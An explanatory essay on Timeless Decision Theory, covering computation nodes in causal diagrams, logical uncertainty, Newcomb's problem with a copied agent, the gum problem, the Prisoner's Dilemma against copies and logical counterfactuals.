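The starting states remain in the diagram as additional parents of the displays. They determine which computation each display depends on, and how reliably. If the agent learned that someone had entered 678 × 978 into the machine on Neptune, she would have to connect its display to a different node.

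Screening off is easier to see with calculators that make mistakes. Suppose each calculator shows the right product 99% of the time and the other candidate 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If an agent doesn't know the product, seeing 669186 on the calculator in Mongolia raises her probability that the one on Neptune shows 669186 from 50% to about 98%. If she already knows the product is 669186, that probability is 99% whatever the calculator in Mongolia shows. Knowing the product therefore screens off the two displays from each other, which knowing the calculators' starting states does not do.

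The displays also provide evidence about the node. If two slightly unreliable calculators show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086, we infer that the product is probably 56,088, much as we infer rain from a wet sidewalk. Yudkowsky called this way of drawing the diagram the most intuitive in a 2010 exchange with Gary Drescher, which Drescher published as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. But Yudkowsky suspected that a more principled diagram would represent uncertainty about which mathematical fact affects each calculator.

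A coincidence doesn't require a node. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

### Algorithms and computations

An algorithm is a procedure that can take many inputs, such as long multiplication. A computation is an algorithm with fixed inputs, such as long multiplication applied to 678 and 987. Two identical calculators run the same algorithms, but they will usually show different numbers if people key in different sums. Only the computation has a single output, so the node has to stand for the computation.

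Two machines can run the same algorithm and produce different outputs if their inputs differ, as can two agents who share a decision procedure but have seen different things. Different algorithms can also be guaranteed to give the same output. One machine might find 678 × 987 by long multiplication, while another multiplies 678 by 1,000 and subtracts 13 × 678. The second machine gets 678,000 − 8,814 = 669,186, the same answer as the first. Logical dependence, the link between processes that must agree although neither causes the other, therefore covers provably equivalent computations as well as identical ones.

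The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a machine is running. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The machine computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means to us, but it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. The physics of the machine doesn't determine which description is right. MacAskill is criticizing functional decision theory, TDT's successor, but his objection applies equally to TDT's computation nodes.

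The minus sign matters little, because the displays depend on each other on either reading. Anyone who sees 669186 on our calculator can work out what the foreign one shows. MacAskill's wider point is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's states, and there may be many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might then run the agent's decision algorithm, and she would have to treat the economy as depending on her choice.

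One possible answer is that a node belongs in the diagram only if it helps the agent predict something. A contrived mapping doesn't help, because she would need to know what the economy was doing before she could construct the mapping. This answer seems right for extreme cases, but it is far from the general account of computation that MacAskill asks for.

### Can a fixed sum have a probability?

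A probability can describe what an agent knows about a fact that is already fixed. The number in a sealed envelope is fixed, but an agent who hasn't seen it can give it a probability of one in six. In the same way, an agent who hasn't calculated 678 × 987 can give 669168 a probability of 50%, even though the product has always been 669186.

The two kinds of ignorance do differ in how we can remove them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know that the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have worked it out. We can settle the digit by thought alone, but we can't learn how the coin landed that way. Thought can also settle what the calculators display. Since 8 × 7 is 56, the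 product of 678 and 987 must end in 6, which rules out 669168. An agent who notices this becomes certain of both displays without looking at either.

Unlike the die roll, the product couldn't have come out differently, so it is hard to say what follows from supposing another output. But the agent can be unsure what the product is without supposing a different one.

### The logically omniscient reasoner

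A logically omniscient reasoner knows everything that follows from her beliefs. She would know the product as soon as she knew what the calculators were computing, so she would have no use for the node. Standard probability theory describes such a reasoner, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies any true claim about a digit of π, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of 678 × 987 = 669186.

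Strictly speaking, then, the agent's 50% breaks the rules of the probability theory behind Pearl's diagrams. The best reply is that no actual reasoner can follow those rules. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes probabilities that obey them as the final state of knowledge of someone who could think forever. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich logical theory, so faster hardware wouldn't solve the problem. An agent making a decision also needs the node because she doesn't know the output of her own decision procedure until she has finished deciding.

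An agent who isn't logically omniscient can lose money to someone who has done a calculation she hasn't. If she gives 669168 a 50% chance of being the product, she will pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is, and anyone who has worked out that it isn't can sell her one without risk. Bayesians usually defend their rules by showing that people who break them can be led into a sure loss. Avoiding sure losses can't be the standard for reasoning about unfinished calculations, and *Embedded Agency* asks what the standard should be instead. Still, treating the displays as independent is a worse mistake than not knowing the product, since a bookmaker can profit from it without knowing the answer.

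### Does a number push electrons?

The node "678 × 987" represents part of an agent's uncertainty. An arrow from it to a display doesn't require a Platonic object, outside space and time, to move matter. The circuits explain each display completely, and an agent who already knew the product could delete the node without changing any of her predictions. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the node only "cause-like". Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a computation is, and say that they speak of a logical object shared by several decision-makers only to simplify the exposition.

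The node differs importantly from Pearl's other variables because an experimenter can't manipulate it. She can wet a sidewalk to see whether it becomes slippery, but she can't change the product of 678 and 987 to see what the calculators do. The case for including the node is that it gets the correlations right.

### Where the probabilities come from

Yudkowsky stipulates the two candidate outputs and the even starting odds in the calculator example. His paper gives no general method for an agent to assign probabilities to the outputs of computations.

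Garrabrant and colleagues later offered a partial solution, called logical induction. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader can still make a limited profit, for example by working out a sum before the prices reflect the answer. A reasoner who meets this standard learns, for example, to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if such digits are hard to predict.

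"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as impractical. The algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so the agent can't use it to decide what probability to give 669186 this afternoon.

Even with the right probabilities, the diagram would be incomplete. The product of 679 and 987 is 987 more than the product of 678 and 987, so anyone who knows either product can work out the other. It isn't clear which way the arrow between their nodes should point. In the exchange with Drescher, Yudkowsky acknowledged that classical logic lacks the direction that causation has.

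*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also acknowledges that Yudkowsky had no complete method for drawing diagrams with computations that are only uncertainly correlated, or with computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. He replied that CDT takes its counterfactual probabilities as given, and that philosophers usually specify the causal structure of their puzzles. But the usual version of Newcomb's problem specifies only that the Predictor is accurate. If the Predictor forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about her in general terms, without simulating her, Yudkowsky had no general rule for drawing the arrow that TDT needs.

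## How timeless decision theory chooses

The arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast is easiest to justify when the Predictor runs an exact copy of her. Like the two calculators, the copy and the original carry out the same computation from the same starting state. Yudkowsky builds his decision procedure on this case.

### Origins

Part of the idea is older than TDT. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked what rational players should do in a symmetrical game if each knows the others are rational. He argued that they will all reason their way to the same choice, so each should make the choice that is best if everybody makes it. He called this superrationality. Altair names it as the inspiration for TDT and finds similar decision schemes in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher later proposed a "metacircular" theory, in which an agent chooses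 the action that implies, by her own methods of inference, the facts she most prefers. Yudkowsky replied to him in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, briefly summarized his theory for people who had been trying to guess it. The post includes a formula and a one-sentence version that begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The 2010 paper contains the long argument and the worked examples, including the one about Andy.

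### Andy and his copy

Andy's mind runs on hardware that other people can copy. He might be a human whose brain someone has scanned and transferred to a computer, or a member of a species that has always been like this. His origin doesn't matter as long as the same state of mind and the same surroundings always produce the same choice. Human brains have random thermal noise, so Yudkowsky supposes that pseudo-random numbers, which a computer can reproduce exactly, replace it.

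The experiment goes like this:

1. At 7:00 the experimenters copy Andy, along with the room he is in.
2. They run the copy and play it a recording, which announces that they have already filled box B or left it empty and asks for a choice.
3. If the copy takes only box B, they put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If the copy takes both boxes, they leave it empty.
4. At 8:00 they play the same recording to the real Andy, and he chooses.

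The recording is true when the real Andy hears it and false when the copy does, but nothing in the room gives this away.

This is still Newcomb's problem. By 8:00 nothing the real Andy does can change how much money is in the box, so the dominance argument applies just as it does in the original. But the experimenters' forecast can't be wrong unless the hardware fails. Some philosophers have argued that Newcomb's problem is logically impossible, and Yudkowsky offers Andy's case as a counterexample.

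The diagram has these arrows:

- Andy's state at 7:00 → simulated Andy's choice, real Andy's choice
- output of Andy's computation → simulated Andy's choice, real Andy's choice
- simulated Andy's choice → contents of box B
- contents of box B, real Andy's choice → payoff

Andy's state at 7:00 is an ordinary common cause of the two choices. An observer who knows that state in full, but hasn't worked out what Andy will decide, still expects the choices to match. She needs the computation node for the same reason she needed one for the calculators.

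So far the diagram only describes what to believe. If an observer thinks it 60% likely that Andy will take only box B, she should also think it 60% likely that the box is full. Andy should use the same diagram when he makes a rough guess about himself. Yudkowsky stresses that someone could accept the diagram and still reject TDT, because the diagram doesn't specify what to do.

### The procedure

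A TDT agent adds the instruction. Put together from the post and the paper, her procedure is:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, with a node for each computation that matters and whose output she doesn't know.
2. Find the node for the computation she is carrying out right now, the one that will return her decision. It needs an arrow to every process that runs this computation or depends on its output.
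3. Update the diagram on what she already knows, including the starting state of her own decision process.
4. For each option, perform surgery on that node to set it to the option, recompute everything downstream, and work out the expected utility.
5. Return the option with the highest figure.

If *N* is the node for her own computation, the value of an option *a* is

T(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*N* = *a*)) × u(*o*)

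where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. With *A* for her physical act, an EDT agent would use P(*o* | *A* = *a*) in the same place, and a CDT agent would use P(*o* | do(*A* = *a*)).

Step 3 is there because people's decisions have causes, such as genes and upbringing, which affect the decision process a person starts out with. Once the agent knows her starting state, that state screens off her decision from these causes, so she learns nothing more about her genes from her decision.

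The formula also refers to itself, since *N* stands for the output of the calculation in which the formula appears. The agent treats this output as an unknown and tries out its possible values. This way she doesn't have to run the whole calculation again inside itself, which would go on forever. Yudkowsky relies on a standard construction from logic that lets a formula refer to itself.

Here is the procedure on Andy's problem:

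- Set the node to "only box B". The simulated Andy takes only box B, the experimenters fill it, and the real Andy takes it. He gets $1,000,000.
- Set the node to "both boxes". The simulated Andy takes both, the experimenters leave box B empty, and the real Andy takes both. He gets $1,000.

So the computation returns "only box B", and it does so in both the simulation and the real room because both Andys are running it. The $1,001,000 prize is not a possible outcome, because the real Andy would have to take both boxes after the simulated one took only box B, and no setting of the node produces that combination. (With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both, the same as Gloria's.)

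A CDT agent can use the same diagram. He intervenes lower down, on the real Andy's choice, which cuts the arrows into that choice and leaves the simulation and the box unchanged. He then finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever is in box B. On this problem, the two theories differ only in which node the agent intervenes on. A TDT agent doesn't believe that her physical act sends money back in time, since the diagram has no arrow from that act to the box's contents.

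### The charge against CDT

Yudkowsky thinks that operating on the lower node is a mistake, and he uses the example of a causal decision theorist called Bob to argue for this. Bob watches a thousand games, and each time a player takes only box B, he correctly expects it to hold a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the Predictor knows he is a causal decision theorist and has left the box empty, so he would get nothing if he took only box B.

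One complaint is that Bob has swapped the model that predicted a thousand games for a different one just because he is now the player. This can cost him money. Suppose the Predictor filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games. Bob treats his choice as independent of the contents, so he gives the box a 63% chance of being full. Someone offers him a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. Bob values this bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so he presses the button. But the Predictor almost always leaves the box empty for people who take both, so he almost always loses the $100.

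A more careful Bob would foresee that he will take both boxes, conclude that box B is probably empty, and turn down the bet. The complaint is therefore valid only against CDT agents who don't use what they know about themselves.

Yudkowsky's other complaint applies to the careful Bob too. When Bob imagines taking only box B and finding it empty, he is imagining that the simulated Bob took two boxes and the real Bob takes one, even though he knows that both carry out the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 equals 669186 in one place and 669168 in another. He proposes that, however an agent models her situation, she should never reason about a world she can already see is contradictory.

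Yudkowsky states an answer that Bob could give. Surgery on the act can mean that an outside force, which the Predictor didn't know about, presses the button for Bob. If that force pressed "only box B", Bob would get nothing. This involves no contradiction, because Bob's computation returned "both boxes" in both places and the force overrode it in one of them.

This probably clears CDT of inconsistency, but Bob's reasoning is still odd. He is deciding what his own deliberation should conclude, and he evaluates one possible conclusion by imagining that he didn't reach it, even though no outside force is going to press the button. A TDT agent also has a difficulty, since she has to imagine her computation returning outputs that it doesn't return. Yudkowsky's defense is that she doesn't yet know which outputs those are.

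### The gum problem

The gum problem involves no simulator. If the agent's computation affects only her own act, then surgery on the node for her computation has the same results as surgery on the act. A TDT agent therefore chews the gum, as a CDT agent does.

Yudkowsky makes the case harder by asking why gum-chewing and the gene are correlated. In a population of CDT agents, everyone would start chewing as soon as the second study came out, and chewing would no longer indicate who has the gene. For the correlation to last, carriers and non-carriers have to decide differently. So he imagines that people without the gene run a computation E, which follows EDT and returns "avoid gum", while carriers run a different computation X, which returns "chew". All carriers now run the same computation, so its node has many outgoing arrows.

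The diagram looks like this:

- gene, output of E, output of X → whether a person chews
- gene, whether she chews → throat abscesses

In a carrier of the gene, only the output of X affects what she does, and in anyone else, only the output of E does. But no arrow runs from the gene to E or X, because the gene affects which computation a person's brain carries out and can't affect what that computation returns. Similarly, a factory can build either an adding machine or a multiplying machine, but it can't change what 678 × 987 equals.

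Suppose a TDT agent runs X. If she knows this, she also knows that she has the gene, and by the gum table her chance of dying is 89% if X returns "chew" and 99% if it returns "avoid". If she isn't sure which computation she runs, she might give the gene a 50% chance. Without the gene, she would run E and avoid gum whatever X returns, with an 11% chance of dying. Her overall chance of dying is then 50% if X returns "chew" and 55% if it returns "avoid". The probability that she has the gene doesn't depend on what X returns, because the gene isn't downstream of X. She chews because that gives her a lower chance of dying, whether or not she knows that she runs X.

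An EDT agent in this population sees that everyone who chews gum is a carrier. She compares an 89% chance of death if she chews with an 11% chance if she doesn't, and avoids gum. Yudkowsky objects to her reasoning as he did to Bob's. When a person who may be a carrier thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene", she imagines her own decision changing while the other carriers go on chewing. But if X returned "avoid", all of them would avoid gum, and avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

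The example is a little unfair to EDT. Only non-carriers run E, so an EDT agent who noticed how she was reasoning could conclude that she lacks the gene. She would then compare 8% with 11% and chew. Yudkowsky has to stipulate that his evidential reasoners don't make this inference, which amounts to ruling out the tickle defense. The TDT agent gets the right answer whether or not she can tell which computation she is running.

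This gives TDT a reply to Nozick's challenge. In Newcomb's problem the hidden fact depends on what the agent's computation returns, whereas in the gum problem the hidden fact helps determine which computation she runs.

The theory's choice doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. In Newcomb's Soda, subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The chocolate soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda gives them one for vanilla. Each subject then picks an ice cream. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

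| | Eats chocolate | Eats vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an EDT agent | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Value to a CDT or TDT agent | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An EDT agent eats chocolate, although she would have committed to vanilla if asked before drinking the soda. CDT and TDT agents eat vanilla, since their choice doesn't affect which soda they got.

If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, Newcomb's problem has the same evidential and causal stakes as the choice between chocolate and vanilla. Nozick's idea that people add up evidential and causal value with fixed weights therefore can't explain anyone who takes one box and eats vanilla. Yudkowsky asked four friends about both problems. Three were one-boxers, and all three settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. The sample is small, but the combination evidently appeals to some people, and TDT agents choose it too.

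### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's problem has a Predictor in it, which many people find far-fetched. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs only two players. Each chooses, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. They play once. Altair ranks the four possible payoffs and suggests using the ranks as the numbers:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
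|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 2 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so CDT agents always defect. Two CDT agents playing each other get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

When the agent plays against an exact copy of herself, both players run TDT, and the computation node has an arrow to each player's choice. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 3, whereas if she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 2. She therefore cooperates, and so does the copy. This is Hofstadter's superrationality with the specific condition that the players' choices depend on the same computation.

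This works only if the arrows represent logical dependence, a point *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes about functional decision theory, TDT's successor. In a purely physical causal diagram, the twin's choice isn't downstream of the agent's, even if the agent chooses a general policy instead of a single act.

Usually the agent won't know that she is facing a copy. Altair handles this by giving the other player's choice two parents, the TDT node and a node for whatever other procedure the other player might be using. In the simplest case, let *r* be the probability that the other player runs TDT, and let *c* be the probability that she cooperates if she doesn't. Then the expected payoffs are:

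- cooperate: *r* × 3 + (1 − *r*) × (1 + 2*c*)
- defect: *r* × 2 + (1 − *r*) × (2 + 2*c*)

The difference is 2*r* − 1, so the agent cooperates only if she thinks it more likely than not that the other player runs TDT. It doesn't matter how generous the other kind of player is.

A TDT agent therefore defects in several situations:

- She defects against someone who always cooperates, because this gets her 4 instead of 3.
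- She defects against a CDT agent, who will defect anyway.
- She defects against a stranger if she has no reason to think that the stranger reasons as she does.

Partial similarity can be enough to justify cooperating, but it has to be quite strong. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers a player whose decision is 80% correlated with the agent's. If this means that the other player matches her choice 80% of the time, then on Altair's numbers cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, so she cooperates. Below 75% she would defect. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing was worthwhile even with a Predictor barely better than a coin toss, because the prize for a match was a thousand times larger than the sum she gave up.

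The threshold also makes TDT agents exploitable. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagines someone who must submit a program to play against TDT agents. The agents know which program she submitted, but each has an even chance of facing it or another agent like itself. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. If she submits a CDT program, the TDT agents expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate, and her program defects and gets 6. If she submits a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5, so even a TDT agent in her position would submit the CDT program.

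This looks like a case in which a TDT agent would rather have a different rule. Yudkowsky replied that it falls outside the problems for which he claimed reflective consistency, because the other programs respond to how her program's decision depends on theirs, not just to what it decides. He also wondered whether the other programs might do better by defecting against anyone who submits a CDT program, to discourage this. That raises the question of who gets to commit first, which he said he didn't know how to answer.

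### The missing algorithm

The paper's section on the timeless decision procedure is about two pages long and describes the procedure only in words. Yudkowsky writes that he will delay the formal algorithm because he wants to add some significant extra steps and first needs to work through a problem that shows why they are necessary. He says the steps are related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Roughly, a choice is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after learning that she had decided on it.

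The paper never gives the algorithm or the extra steps. Its next and last section, on free will and determinism, includes expected-utility formulas for EDT and CDT but none for TDT. The missing steps are hard to guess. One-boxing isn't ratifiable by Jeffrey's own standard, because someone who has decided to take only box B should expect it to be full, and would then prefer to take both. Yudkowsky must have had in mind something different enough from Jeffrey's standard to leave his own answer to Newcomb's problem intact.

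Altair's paper fills part of the gap. All three theories use the same formula in it, and they differ only in how they modify the causal diagram before applying it. For TDT, the modification goes like this:

1. Go through the diagram and mark every node that is the result of a computation.
2. Group together the nodes that are results of the same computation.
3. Give each group a new parent, which represents the computation's output.
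4. Treat the parent that represents the agent's own decision process as the decision, and calculate as a CDT agent would.

This procedure is precise enough to work through the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a programmer could implement the last two steps. The first two are harder, because deciding where to put the nodes and what probabilities to attach to them "is not yet an algorithmic process", according to Altair. It is also not entirely clear which uncertainties need a node. If the universe is deterministic, every uncertain event follows from the laws of physics and the starting conditions, so an agent could in principle treat a coin toss as a calculation she hasn't finished.

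Altair also discusses attempts to get similar behavior from actual programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that a program which cooperates only with exact duplicates of itself will achieve mutual cooperation with them. Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 version cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two such programs cooperate even if their code differs. But Slepnev's program also cooperates with opponents that would have cooperated no matter what, and a TDT agent would defect against those. When Altair wrote, it was an open question whether a program of this kind could behave as TDT requires. Ten years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still lists "something like a formal theory of logical causality" among the things TDT's successor needs.

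## What it means to suppose a different output

A TDT agent compares her options by setting the node for her computation to each one in turn. But if she is deterministic, her computation has only one output, just as 678 × 987 has only one product. For every option she rejects, she has therefore supposed that a fixed calculation returns something it doesn't, which is called a logical counterfactual.

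To suppose a different output, a TDT agent has to suppose that a piece of mathematics is different. Most counterfactuals don't require this. If the sprinkler had been off this morning, a valve somewhere would have been shut, but arithmetic would have been the same. Surgery on a physical act is similar, because an outside force could move the agent's hand without changing any mathematics.

The standard tools fail here. On David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every conditional that starts from A counts as true. It would then be true that if 678 × 987 were 669168, the agent would be a millionaire, and also true that she would be penniless. Conditional probability fails too, because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, an agent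 who is certain that she won't do A has to divide zero by zero to find P(B | A).

Still, some questions about impossible suppositions seem to have right answers. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives an example from computer science. Nobody has settled whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check (whether P = NP). If they could, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. That conditional would still seem right after somebody proved that P and NP differ. In formal logic, though, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so after the proof it would be equally valid to conclude that if P = NP, the cryptography would not fail.

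### Known and unknown impossibilities

Yudkowsky criticizes Bob, the causal decision theorist, for imagining a world that Bob can see is contradictory, in which one computation returns two different outputs. Near the end of his paper, Yudkowsky concedes that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, one for every option she turns down. But he claims that, unlike Bob, she doesn't know which of her imagined worlds are impossible until she has decided.

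Yudkowsky compares this to reasoning about Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Before anyone proved it, a mathematician could reason sensibly about a world where it was false. Now anyone who supposes it false can derive a contradiction and, from that, anything else. An agent may have a good idea of what she will decide, but in his view she doesn't know it as a logical fact as long as there is even a tiny chance that more thought would change her mind.

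Her ignorance explains why deliberating isn't absurd, but not what the imagined worlds contain. Mathematicians used ordinary logic to explore the possibility that Fermat was wrong, and found a contradiction. In the 1980s they showed that any solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to a peculiar kind of curve, and Andrew Wiles then proved that no such curve exists. An agent who knew her own program and explored her options this way for long enough could find contradictions in the ones she was going to reject. She needs a rule for what follows from each supposition, and it must still work when she knows herself well.

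TDT's rule is to perform surgery on the node, and Yudkowsky has further arguments for it.

### Trying the other act once

One argument is that a TDT agent can test her predictions by taking both boxes once, out of curiosity. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, she expects $11,000 from taking both, and she will get that amount on average if the Predictor foresees her experiment as well as it foresees anything else.

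A CDT agent has more trouble with this test. In an ordinary game she expects $10,000 from taking only box B. If she takes it alone just once, and the Predictor foresees this with its usual accuracy, she will get $990,000 on average. To predict that average correctly, she has to change her estimates for that round to $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. Yudkowsky objects that we don't let physicists switch to a rival theory's predictions whenever they plan an unusual experiment.

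He thinks EDT fails a similar test in the gum problem. Suppose abscesses are painful but not fatal, and each day brings a fresh risk of one. An EDT agent without the gene avoids gum because people who chew it get a lot of abscesses. If she chewed it for a few months, she would find that her own rate stayed low.

Yudkowsky also gives the causal decision theorist's reply, which is that the experiment should instead have an outside force, unknown to the Predictor, press the button. If it presses "only box B" for a CDT agent, she will average $10,000, as she predicted. If it presses "both boxes" for a TDT agent, she will average $991,000 and see that two boxes are better than one.

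The causal theorist's experiment is closer to normal scientific practice. Someone who wants to know whether wet sidewalks cause rain pours the water herself. If she waited for a sidewalk to get wet on its own, whatever made it wet might also explain the rain. An agent's curiosity creates the same problem if she already had it when the Predictor examined her, because it then influences both her act and the contents of the box. The TDT agent can answer that she is making a decision and wants to know what would follow from each decision she might reach, not what would happen if something pushed her.

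Neither experiment settles the dispute. Yudkowsky admits that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable in this respect, because they differ over the consequences of decisions that the agent doesn't make. A trial round can't test those consequences either. An agent who takes both boxes out of curiosity has different inputs from an agent who isn't curious, so she runs a different computation and doesn't observe what would have happened if the ordinary computation had returned "both boxes". The result also depends on whether the Predictor foresees her whim. If something the Predictor couldn't have known about set off the whim after the examination, she would average $991,000, just as if an outside force had pressed the button.

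TDT is simpler than CDT because it uses the same predictions in ordinary rounds and in foreseen experiments. This simplicity is an advantage, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened.

### One diagram for everyone, and winning

Yudkowsky also argues that a TDT agent uses the same diagram for herself as for anyone else in her position, whereas Bob predicts a thousand players with one model and himself with another. He points out that Pearl's surgery assumes an experimenter outside the diagram, but a diagram of the whole universe would include every experimenter, so nobody would be outside it to intervene. An agent is made of the same matter as everything else, and a falling anvil could injure her. Yudkowsky therefore prefers a theory that doesn't place the agent outside the world she is reasoning about.

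This argument supports the diagram more than it supports TDT's way of using it, since a CDT agent can use the same diagram. A TDT agent performs surgery only on the node for her own computation, so she too treats herself as a special case when she decides.

His last argument is that TDT wins. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so he thinks an agent should imagine counterfactuals in whatever way brings her the best results. But two-boxers like Rachel deny that winnings show who chose better. The argument also gives the agent little help with unfamiliar problems. She can compare the winnings of different rules only after someone has stated each rule precisely enough to apply it.

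### Which other computations change

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) examine two ways of making the rule precise in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and in their shorter paper. They are writing about updateless decision theory, a relative of TDT that also sets the output of the agent's algorithm rather than her physical act.

One way to suppose a different output is to perform surgery on a diagram like Yudkowsky's. The results depend on whether the arrows are right, and nobody can check these arrows by experiment. Suppose we set the node for 678 × 987 to 669,168, which is not the true product. The displays in Mongolia and on Neptune change to match. If the machine that subtracts 13 × 678 from 678,000 must also show 669,168, then either 13 × 678 is now 8,832 instead of 8,814, or the subtraction comes out wrong. Surgery alone doesn't determine which of these happens, or whether 679 × 987 stays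 at 670,173 or falls to 670,155, which is 987 more than the false product.

An agent's decision raises the same difficulty. She has to recognize other instances of her algorithm even if someone wrote them in a different programming language or deliberately disguised them. She also has to account for opponents who aren't exact copies of her. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right diagram seems to have two arrows into the opponent's choice, one from the agent's algorithm and one from a random variable. It is much less clear what to draw if the opponent's program correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or if the opponent relies on a rough model of her.

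On this last case, Yudkowsky points out that one calculation can reliably predict another without repeating it. In a well-known story, the young Gauss knew at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050, without adding them one by one. A Predictor might similarly leave out details that don't affect the decision, such as the color of the walls. If its simplified calculation provably gives the same answer as the agent's, the two can share a node. If it is only very likely to give the same answer, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's node to the physical forecast. He reasons that changing the agent's algorithm would change the forecast, but tampering with the forecast wouldn't change the agent. He calls this solution somewhat ad hoc and says it will have to be abandoned if someone finds a case where it fails.

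Martin Gardner suggested a version of Newcomb's problem where the ambiguity is harder to avoid. Box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it, and the agent can't work out whether the number is prime. If it is, she gets $1,000,000. The Predictor wrote down a prime only if it expected her to take just that box. Gardner observed that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that an agent can't change her own decision either, since it too is the output of a fixed computation. He prefers to say that her decision *determines* the outcome without changing anything.

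That wording still leaves open what to suppose. If the agent imagines deciding differently, she might imagine a different number on the paper, or that the number in front of her has different factors. The diagram suggests a different number, because its arrows run from her computation to the forecast and then to what the Predictor wrote, but she can already see which number that is.

### Deriving consequences by proof

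Soares and Fallenstein's other approach does without the diagram. If the environment is a program, it contains the agent's program, and logic can show what the environment does when the agent's program returns a given act. The procedure works like this:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the available acts. For each one, check whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves "if the agent's program returns this act, this outcome follows".
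3. Return the first act for which there is such a proof.

Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. She gets 3 if she alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. The procedure first searches for a proof that some act leads to a payoff of 3. It finds none, because the copy will do whatever she does. It then searches for a proof that some act leads to 2, finds one for cooperating, and returns "cooperate". The procedure doesn't need to be given the copy's location or a graph with an arrow to the copy.

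No computer could run this procedure in general, because it requires determining whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. They are more concerned that the necessary proofs may not exist in environments that involve chance or contain other agents searching for proofs about this agent.

The procedure can also go wrong in very simple cases. Suppose we use it to find the best option for a program that always returns "Low". "High" would lead to an outcome worth 3, "Med" to 2 and "Low" to 1. We can easily prove that the program never returns "Med". By the principle of explosion, we can then prove that if the program returns "Med", the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure considers "Med" before "High", it will recommend "Med".

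This error can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself, a result that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose there were a proof that the procedure never returns some act. By explosion, there would also be a proof that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure would then either return the act, which can't happen if the axioms are consistent, or return another act that it had already proved leads to the best outcome, in which case it really would get that outcome. If there is no proof that the procedure never returns some act, the error doesn't arise.

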